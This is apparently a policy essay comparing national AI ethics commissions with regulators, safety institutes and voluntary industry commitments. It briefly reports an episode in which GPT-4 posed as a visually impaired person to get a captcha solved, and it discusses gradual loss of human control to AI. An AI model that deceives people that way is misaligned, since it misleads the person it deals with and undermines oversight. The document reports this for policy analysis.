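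The commission heard 55 witnesses or groups of witnesses and made 18 recommendations. Gènéthique's *Rapport de la commission « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026) notes that it delivered its report to the President on 10 November. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Protéger sans empêcher* reports people's growing reliance on AI for thinking, emotional dependence on AI companions, fake sexual or humiliating images aimed mainly at women, and the use of chatbots to decide how to vote. Like the ethics committee, the commission held that users and their families should not carry the burden of protection.

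The ethics committee may have had some influence through Serena Villata, one of the commission's three chairs, and Célia Zolynski, another commission member, who both sit on the committee. But the arrangement also shows how easily a government can bypass a standing ethics body by giving an awkward or urgent question to another panel. The ethics committee has no right to be consulted first.

### How the judgements of 2023 have aged

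Both reports relied on views about what AI could do. The French committee thought the trend towards gigantic models was in doubt and that larger models would not necessarily perform better. It pointed out that Google's PaLM 2 had fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than its predecessor. It called artificial general intelligence an unreachable horizon and thought companies talked about it partly to gain a strong position in debates over regulation.

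The narrow point about size has held up fairly well. At a hearing of the French parliament's technology assessment office on 2 April 2026, Patrick Pérez, who runs the AI laboratory Kyutai, credited recent gains to the use of outside tools and to reasoning techniques, which let a model break a hard question into simpler ones (Opecst, *Audition publique sur « Où va l’IA »*, 2026). He added that developers now use large models to train lighter, faster and better ones.

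But anyone who took the committee's doubt as a sign that progress would slow was badly misled. Pérez said that in a single year language models had gone from primary-school to university level in some fields, and that AI agents had transformed software development. By late 2026, AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that experts had failed to settle for decades. Whether this amounts to general intelligence depends on the definition, but the committee, as a public body, was far too confident in calling it "unreachable" in 2023.

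The German Council made a safer claim about insight and feelings, because no performance test can show whether a machine has them. But in one place it also inferred from the body's role in human thought that there is a limit to how far AI can be developed. Progress since then does not support such a limit on what AI can do.

Some experts still hold the older view. Raja Chatila, one of the three rapporteurs of the French opinion and now a member of the permanent committee, told the April hearing that so-called reasoning models create only a kind of illusion of reasoning. He was speaking as a scientific adviser to the parliamentary office, not for the committee. In the same speech he asked whether human control of AI would always be possible, so doubting that a model reasons evidently does not rule out worrying about what it does.

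Much of the moral advice still holds for the same reason. Companies should answer for the harm their models cause whether or not the models understand anything. The French case for testing models before release has become stronger as models have become more capable. The opinion discusses an episode in which GPT-4 posed as a visually impaired person to get someone to solve a captcha for it, and calls this an "illusion" of lying. The word makes little practical difference, because the person would have received false information either way and the recommended tests would check for this sort of behaviour.

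Other advice depends more on what models can do. The French committee wanted developers to keep restrictions on models proportionate to proven risks. That is reasonable if the likely harm is an offensive paragraph, but much less so if a model might help someone make a weapon, because it could take a disaster to prove the risk. The committee was also convinced that language models benefit from open release, though it attached conditions and compared the problem to dangerous research in biology. Nobody can recall a published model once others have copied it, so the balance shifts against open release as open models become more capable.

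The German position on doctors has a similar weakness. The Council opposes fully replacing doctors with AI because this would endanger patients' well-being and because patients need a human being to deal with. If AI working alone came to treat some illnesses better than doctors do, the first reason would fail for those illnesses, and the Council's demand for access to superior tools would support replacing doctors there. The second reason would remain, but the Council would have to say how much worse an outcome patients should accept in order to deal with a human being.

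The more serious result of underestimating AI was that the councils left out important questions. The French members regarded talk of general intelligence as a distraction from concrete problems, so they had no reason to ask who should decide whether to build it. Mills thinks a commission exists to answer that question. Members who write about a fast-moving technology could guard against mistaken forecasts by stating which recommendations depend on them and reviewing those recommendations every year. A standing commission is well placed to do that, but only if it has members and keeps the subject on its agenda.

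### Ethics review in China

China relies heavily on ethics review committees within individual institutions. National trial measures in force since December 2023 require universities, hospitals, research institutes and companies that work in the life sciences, medicine or AI to set up such a committee if their research involves sensitive areas. The committee examines individual projects and can approve them, demand changes or reject them. It is closer to an American institutional review board than to the German Ethics Council.

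If a project is on an official list of high-risk activities, the institution must get the committee's approval and also submit the project to a second review by outside experts, which the responsible local or sector authority arranges. The list includes systems that join humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour or health, highly autonomous decision systems used where safety is at stake, and algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. The inclusion of these algorithms suggests that the state is protecting its own control as well as the public.

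In August 2025 China's industry ministry and other departments published draft measures that adapt the country's ethics review system to AI. The approach is attractive for frontier AI because reviewers can stop a project before it starts, while government advisers depend on someone acting on their report. But first-round reviewers serve the institution whose work they judge. They also take the purpose of the technology largely as given, so they don't address the broader questions that a national commission would. China has a separate national science and technology ethics committee to guide the whole system.

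### Denmark, Singapore and UNESCO

Denmark's government set up a Data Ethics Council in 2019 to advise on the use of data by companies and public authorities. This arguably gave Denmark a national ethics committee devoted to digital technology before France, which claimed in a 2024 announcement that no other nation had one. The clearest effect on policy came from the temporary expert group that recommended the council in 2018, rather than from the standing council itself. The group also proposed that large companies report on their data ethics policies, and Denmark made this a legal requirement under which a company must either describe its policy or explain why it has none.

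Singapore announced its Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data in 2018, chaired by a former attorney-general and with members from technology companies including Google, Microsoft and Alibaba. The council helped the authorities with a voluntary model framework for AI governance for companies, which they published in January 2019 and revised a year later. The council had the industry knowledge that the French committee lacked, but the companies represented on it had an interest in keeping the rules voluntary.

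UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. It mildly endorses national AI ethics commissions as bodies that can be important in putting its aims into practice. It doesn't specify their members or powers, or require states to create them. A government could follow the recommendation with a statutory council like Germany's, a panel of executives like Singapore's, or no commission at all.

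## Would regulators, safety institutes or the market do the job better?

Some critics think ethics panels do harm, because governments and companies can use a panel's deliberations as a reason to put off binding rules. They call this ethics washing. If they are right, a government worried about frontier AI should put its effort into laws and inspectors, and a commission might delay both.

### The charge of ethics washing

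The best-known case is the expert group that wrote the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI. Thomas Metzinger (2019), a philosopher at the University of Mainz who sat on the group, defined ethics washing as cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation, in slides for a European Parliament event that March. Of the group's 52 members, 23 came from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society. Only four members were philosophers. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry representatives by including lobbying associations.

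Metzinger said that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the job of drawing up "red lines", meaning things nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens as China does, identifying people automatically by their faces, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI. Industry members then pressed the group to drop the term. The final guidelines describe tensions between principles that developers should weigh and document, and contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable".

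The group also cut a section on long-term risks, which warned that AI systems might one day become intelligent enough to act independently of people. Metzinger thought this very unlikely but worth guarding against. This time the pressure came from two ethicists, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, who threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. A footnote remained, saying that many members considered such risks unrealistic. For frontier AI, this section was probably the more serious loss, and a rule against industry influence would not have prevented it.

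Most of this account comes from people who lost the argument. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer groups, also blamed industry, and the lobbyist she named declined to comment. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared Metzinger's disappointment, but Häggström had worked with Metzinger on passages the group did not use. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger still called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject.

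There is some direct evidence of delay. According to Klöver and Fanta, the group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because it feared the guidelines would be late. But the European Union eventually passed the AI Act in 2024, which bans social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Autonomous weapons are the only item on Metzinger's list that the Act does not address, because it does not cover military uses.

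Klöver and Fanta also suspected Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a temporary panel of 16 experts, of being a substitute for regulation. But in October 2019 it recommended binding rules graded by risk, with bans for the worst uses, and the AI Act later took a similar approach. So ethics panels can call for regulation as well as delay it. The European group was also unusual for an ethics panel because half its members represented the industry it was advising on, which isn't true of the German Ethics Council or the French digital committee.

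### Bietti's reply and some design rules

Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar at Northeastern University, accepts that technology companies use the language of ethics to resist regulation. But she argues in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that many critics now treat moral philosophy as if it were the same thing as a company's ethics board. She sees moral philosophy as a way of inquiring into what people should do, which they can use to judge any arrangement, including an ethics board.

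Metzinger's own complaint supports Bietti. His view that some uses of AI should be non-negotiable is a moral claim, and he wanted more professional ethics in Europe, with 12.5% of the investment going to a European ethics hub and a network of universities. But Bietti's argument doesn't show that a government needs a commission, because a government could accept all of it and hire philosophers to work for a regulator instead.

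A commission can adopt rules that make ethics washing difficult. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) proposed six minimum conditions for a serious ethics process. Outsiders should take part early and regularly, someone independent should oversee the process, and those in charge should explain their decisions. They should also justify their choice of standards, avoid treating ethics as a replacement for legal rights, and state what happens when their commitments conflict with the law.

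The European case suggests more specific rules. A commission should limit the number of members with a financial interest in AI and publish every member's interests, including research grants. According to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, the European Commission cited personal data when it refused to release its experts' declarations of independence. A commission should also publish its drafts and dissents, so the public can see who removed a red line and why. The government should have to answer recommendations by a deadline, as the American health department had to in the 1970s. The founding law should say that agencies and legislatures need not wait for the commission before acting.

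A founding law also matters because, without one, a government can dissolve the commission whenever it chooses. Google did much the same in 2019, when it set up an outside council to advise it on AI and dissolved it after nine days because of objections to its membership, as *How can we know if you are serious* (2025) recounts.

### Britain's turn to a safety institute

The British government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in its November 2017 budget and appointed a board a year later. The Centre advised ministers on matters such as bias in the algorithms employers use to screen applicants. Ministers intended to establish it in law but never did. Over time its staff put more effort into helping organisations adopt AI and check that it worked properly. The government closed the advisory board in September 2023. In February 2024 it renamed what was left the Responsible Technology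 Adoption Unit, a team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

The AI Safety Institute began separately, as a taskforce on foundation models that the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million to spend. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead it. The taskforce recruited AI researchers who could test models themselves, and its outside advisers were mostly AI scientists and national security officials. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, the month the Centre lost its board, and the AI Safety Institute in November, when Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

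The Centre did not become the Institute, although both bodies belonged to the same department and changed at about the same time. But the government's priorities had clearly moved from independent advice on ethics towards testing.

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. In February the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people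 had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center tests commercial models under voluntary agreements, looks for demonstrable security risks, and is supposed to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

The British institute had about £66 million a year in 2025 and more than 100 technical staff. Congress initially set aside up to $10 million for the American one. Neither can block a model or force a developer to hand one over.

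Safety institutes can find out what a model does without relying on the developer's description. No ethics council has ever been able to do this, and the French committee's mistaken doubts about progress show how much it matters. But ministers decide what an institute is for. The British government dropped bias from its institute's agenda because of its own priorities, which no test result could have settled. By then the Centre, which had studied bias, no longer had an independent board to object.

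### Regulators with power over developers

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, wants a body with much more power. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein 2026) proposes an agency of about five members that could investigate companies, require regular disclosures, make rules and impose fines. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, which courts could probably review. The agency might have to report on the dangers within 90 days of its creation. Sunstein is undecided whether it should license AI companies or take its funding from them.

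An agency like this could make developers reveal what they know and could then act on that information, which suits a technology that changes within months. Its independence is less certain. Sunstein would like to shield the members from political pressure, but he notes that the Supreme Court has recently rejected the idea of independent agencies, except for the Federal Reserve and perhaps a few others. He suggests that a President could publicly promise not to dismiss members without cause, though nobody could enforce the promise. This is probably less of a problem for a purely advisory commission, because it exercises no executive power.

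Sunstein also thinks Congress might require the agency, in "a sentence or two" of the law, to weigh costs against benefits. In those sentences, Congress would have to deal with some hard moral questions, such as how to compare a small chance of catastrophe with large and likely medical benefits.

A bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would create a narrower body, an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that would write enforceable technical standards and security controls, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor,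 asked whether companies preparing for the biggest share offerings in history would restrain themselves voluntarily.

On 29 September 2026 Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected. Roll Call reported this from the Senate floor, and Warner's office confirmed it to Belmore (2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

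### Cruz's objection

Cruz, who stopped a board with power over developers, is also the lead sponsor of S. 5130, the ethics commission bill. A critic who had read Metzinger would find this suspicious, because the commission could only discuss developers and could continue doing so until 2032.

Cruz gave different reasons. He told the Senate that Warner's bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". He said federal standards must also deal with the growing patchwork of state laws. He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China, and warned against legislating hastily. He also said he shared the concerns about safety and was working on a catastrophic-risk bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

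The record doesn't show which reading is right. Cruz introduced S. 5130 two months before Warner's request, with a Democrat as his partner, and nothing in it prevents Congress from also creating a regulator. His objection stopped the Senate from passing Warner's bill without a vote, a step senators often object to. But Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported the same day that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election. Earlier that month, Stan described a draft from Senate negotiators that would have given AI companies a duty of care and overridden state laws. The charge of ethics washing fails if Cruz helps to pass binding rules, but it will look much stronger if the ethics commission is the only thing he gets through Congress, whatever he intended.

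### Voluntary commitments and a single federal law

On the day Cruz objected, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a set of voluntary standards called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) used a phrase from the event to call the standards almost a constitution. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories. The commitment's four points include internal controls and independent audits. The text makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely, and adds that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

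This is market governance with some encouragement from the President. Its main advantage is speed, since the companies could begin at once while Congress was still debating. They also know their own models better than any official does, and the audits could give legislators something tested to write into law later. But Trump replied "Because they're outstanding people" when a reporter asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves.

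Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An audit is worth little if the company being audited chooses what the auditor looks at. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) contains a possible compromise. It discusses a similar offer that AI executives made to the leaders of seven large democracies, and recommends accepting the companies' help with standards on condition that governments and civil society take part and that someone can enforce the result.

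The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that a federal law could help. Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that such a law must replace state laws with one national standard, because experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork is costly, confusing and self-defeating. This is a good reason to have one set of rules, particularly for a model that a company releases everywhere at once, but the rules need not be light. A single strict regulator would remove the patchwork just as well, while a weak federal law that cancelled stronger state ones would leave frontier developers with fewer duties than before.

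### A temporary commission on AI risk

Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, thinks Congress doesn't yet know enough to choose among these plans. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026), she proposes a bipartisan commission that would first report in six months. Its members would include the leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, independent experts, and people from public interest groups and companies, including AI developers. Congress would ask it what the federal government should be able to do, what duties developers and users of AI should have, how they should share information about risks, and which international agreements to seek, including with China.

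The Office of Technology Assessment rated single-topic panels as the worst way to handle bioethics, but Baird's panel has a different purpose, which is to design institutions. The legislators on it could carry its ideas into law. She also avoids the problem Metzinger described, because she wants embedded independent reviewers and government safety reviews to start before the panel reports.

Her timetable is optimistic. She cites a private task force that started work in April 2002 and within six months had produced a plan for sharing intelligence. By her own account, the official commission on the September 11 attacks took another 20 months to include the plan in its findings, and the law came after that.

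### Two questions from November 2026

On 5 November METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR's staff needed internal data and considerable technical skill for this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

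Later that month AI leaders disagreed about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported on 25 November, in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so and in many cases should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta said humans should stay in charge. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Newsweek it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car.

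METR's question has a factual answer, even if it is hard to get. Better measurement would not settle the other dispute. If an AI system made better decisions about taxes or prisons than any elected government, by every measure people could agree on, some people would want to use it. Others would still object that a society should make its own choices and take responsibility for them.

| Kind of body | How fast are a company's models improving? | Should people hand decisions to superintelligent AI? |
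|---|---|---|
| Ethics commission | Advise on how much of the evidence the public should see | Set out the arguments and propose which decisions people should keep |
| Safety institute | Check the estimate if the company allows access | Test how reliable the systems are and whether people could take control back |
| Technical regulator | Demand the data and respond to what it shows | Enforce limits that a legislature has chosen |
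| Companies and markets | Hire an evaluator and choose what to publish | Settle the matter gradually through what they sell and buy |
| Baird's commission | Recommend who should receive such evidence | Propose legal limits, if Congress adds the question to its list |

Market adoption of AI could lead people to give up a great deal of control without anyone having proposed it, which makes the loss easy to overlook. Hospitals, banks and ministries might each let software make a few more decisions because it makes them well. A regulator that checks each product for safety might approve every one of these changes. An ethics commission could consider their combined effect, but it would need a safety institute's findings to know which changes people could still reverse.

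These bodies therefore have different jobs, and they hardly compete for money because an advisory commission costs so little. But they do compete for legislators' time and for the support of voters who want something done. A Congress that had just created a commission might feel less pressure to create a regulator.

But a regulator would make the commission more useful. If Warner's board or Sunstein's agency existed, developers would have to give the government evidence about their newest models. The commissioners could then request that evidence under their right to information from federal agencies, subject to any secrecy rules.
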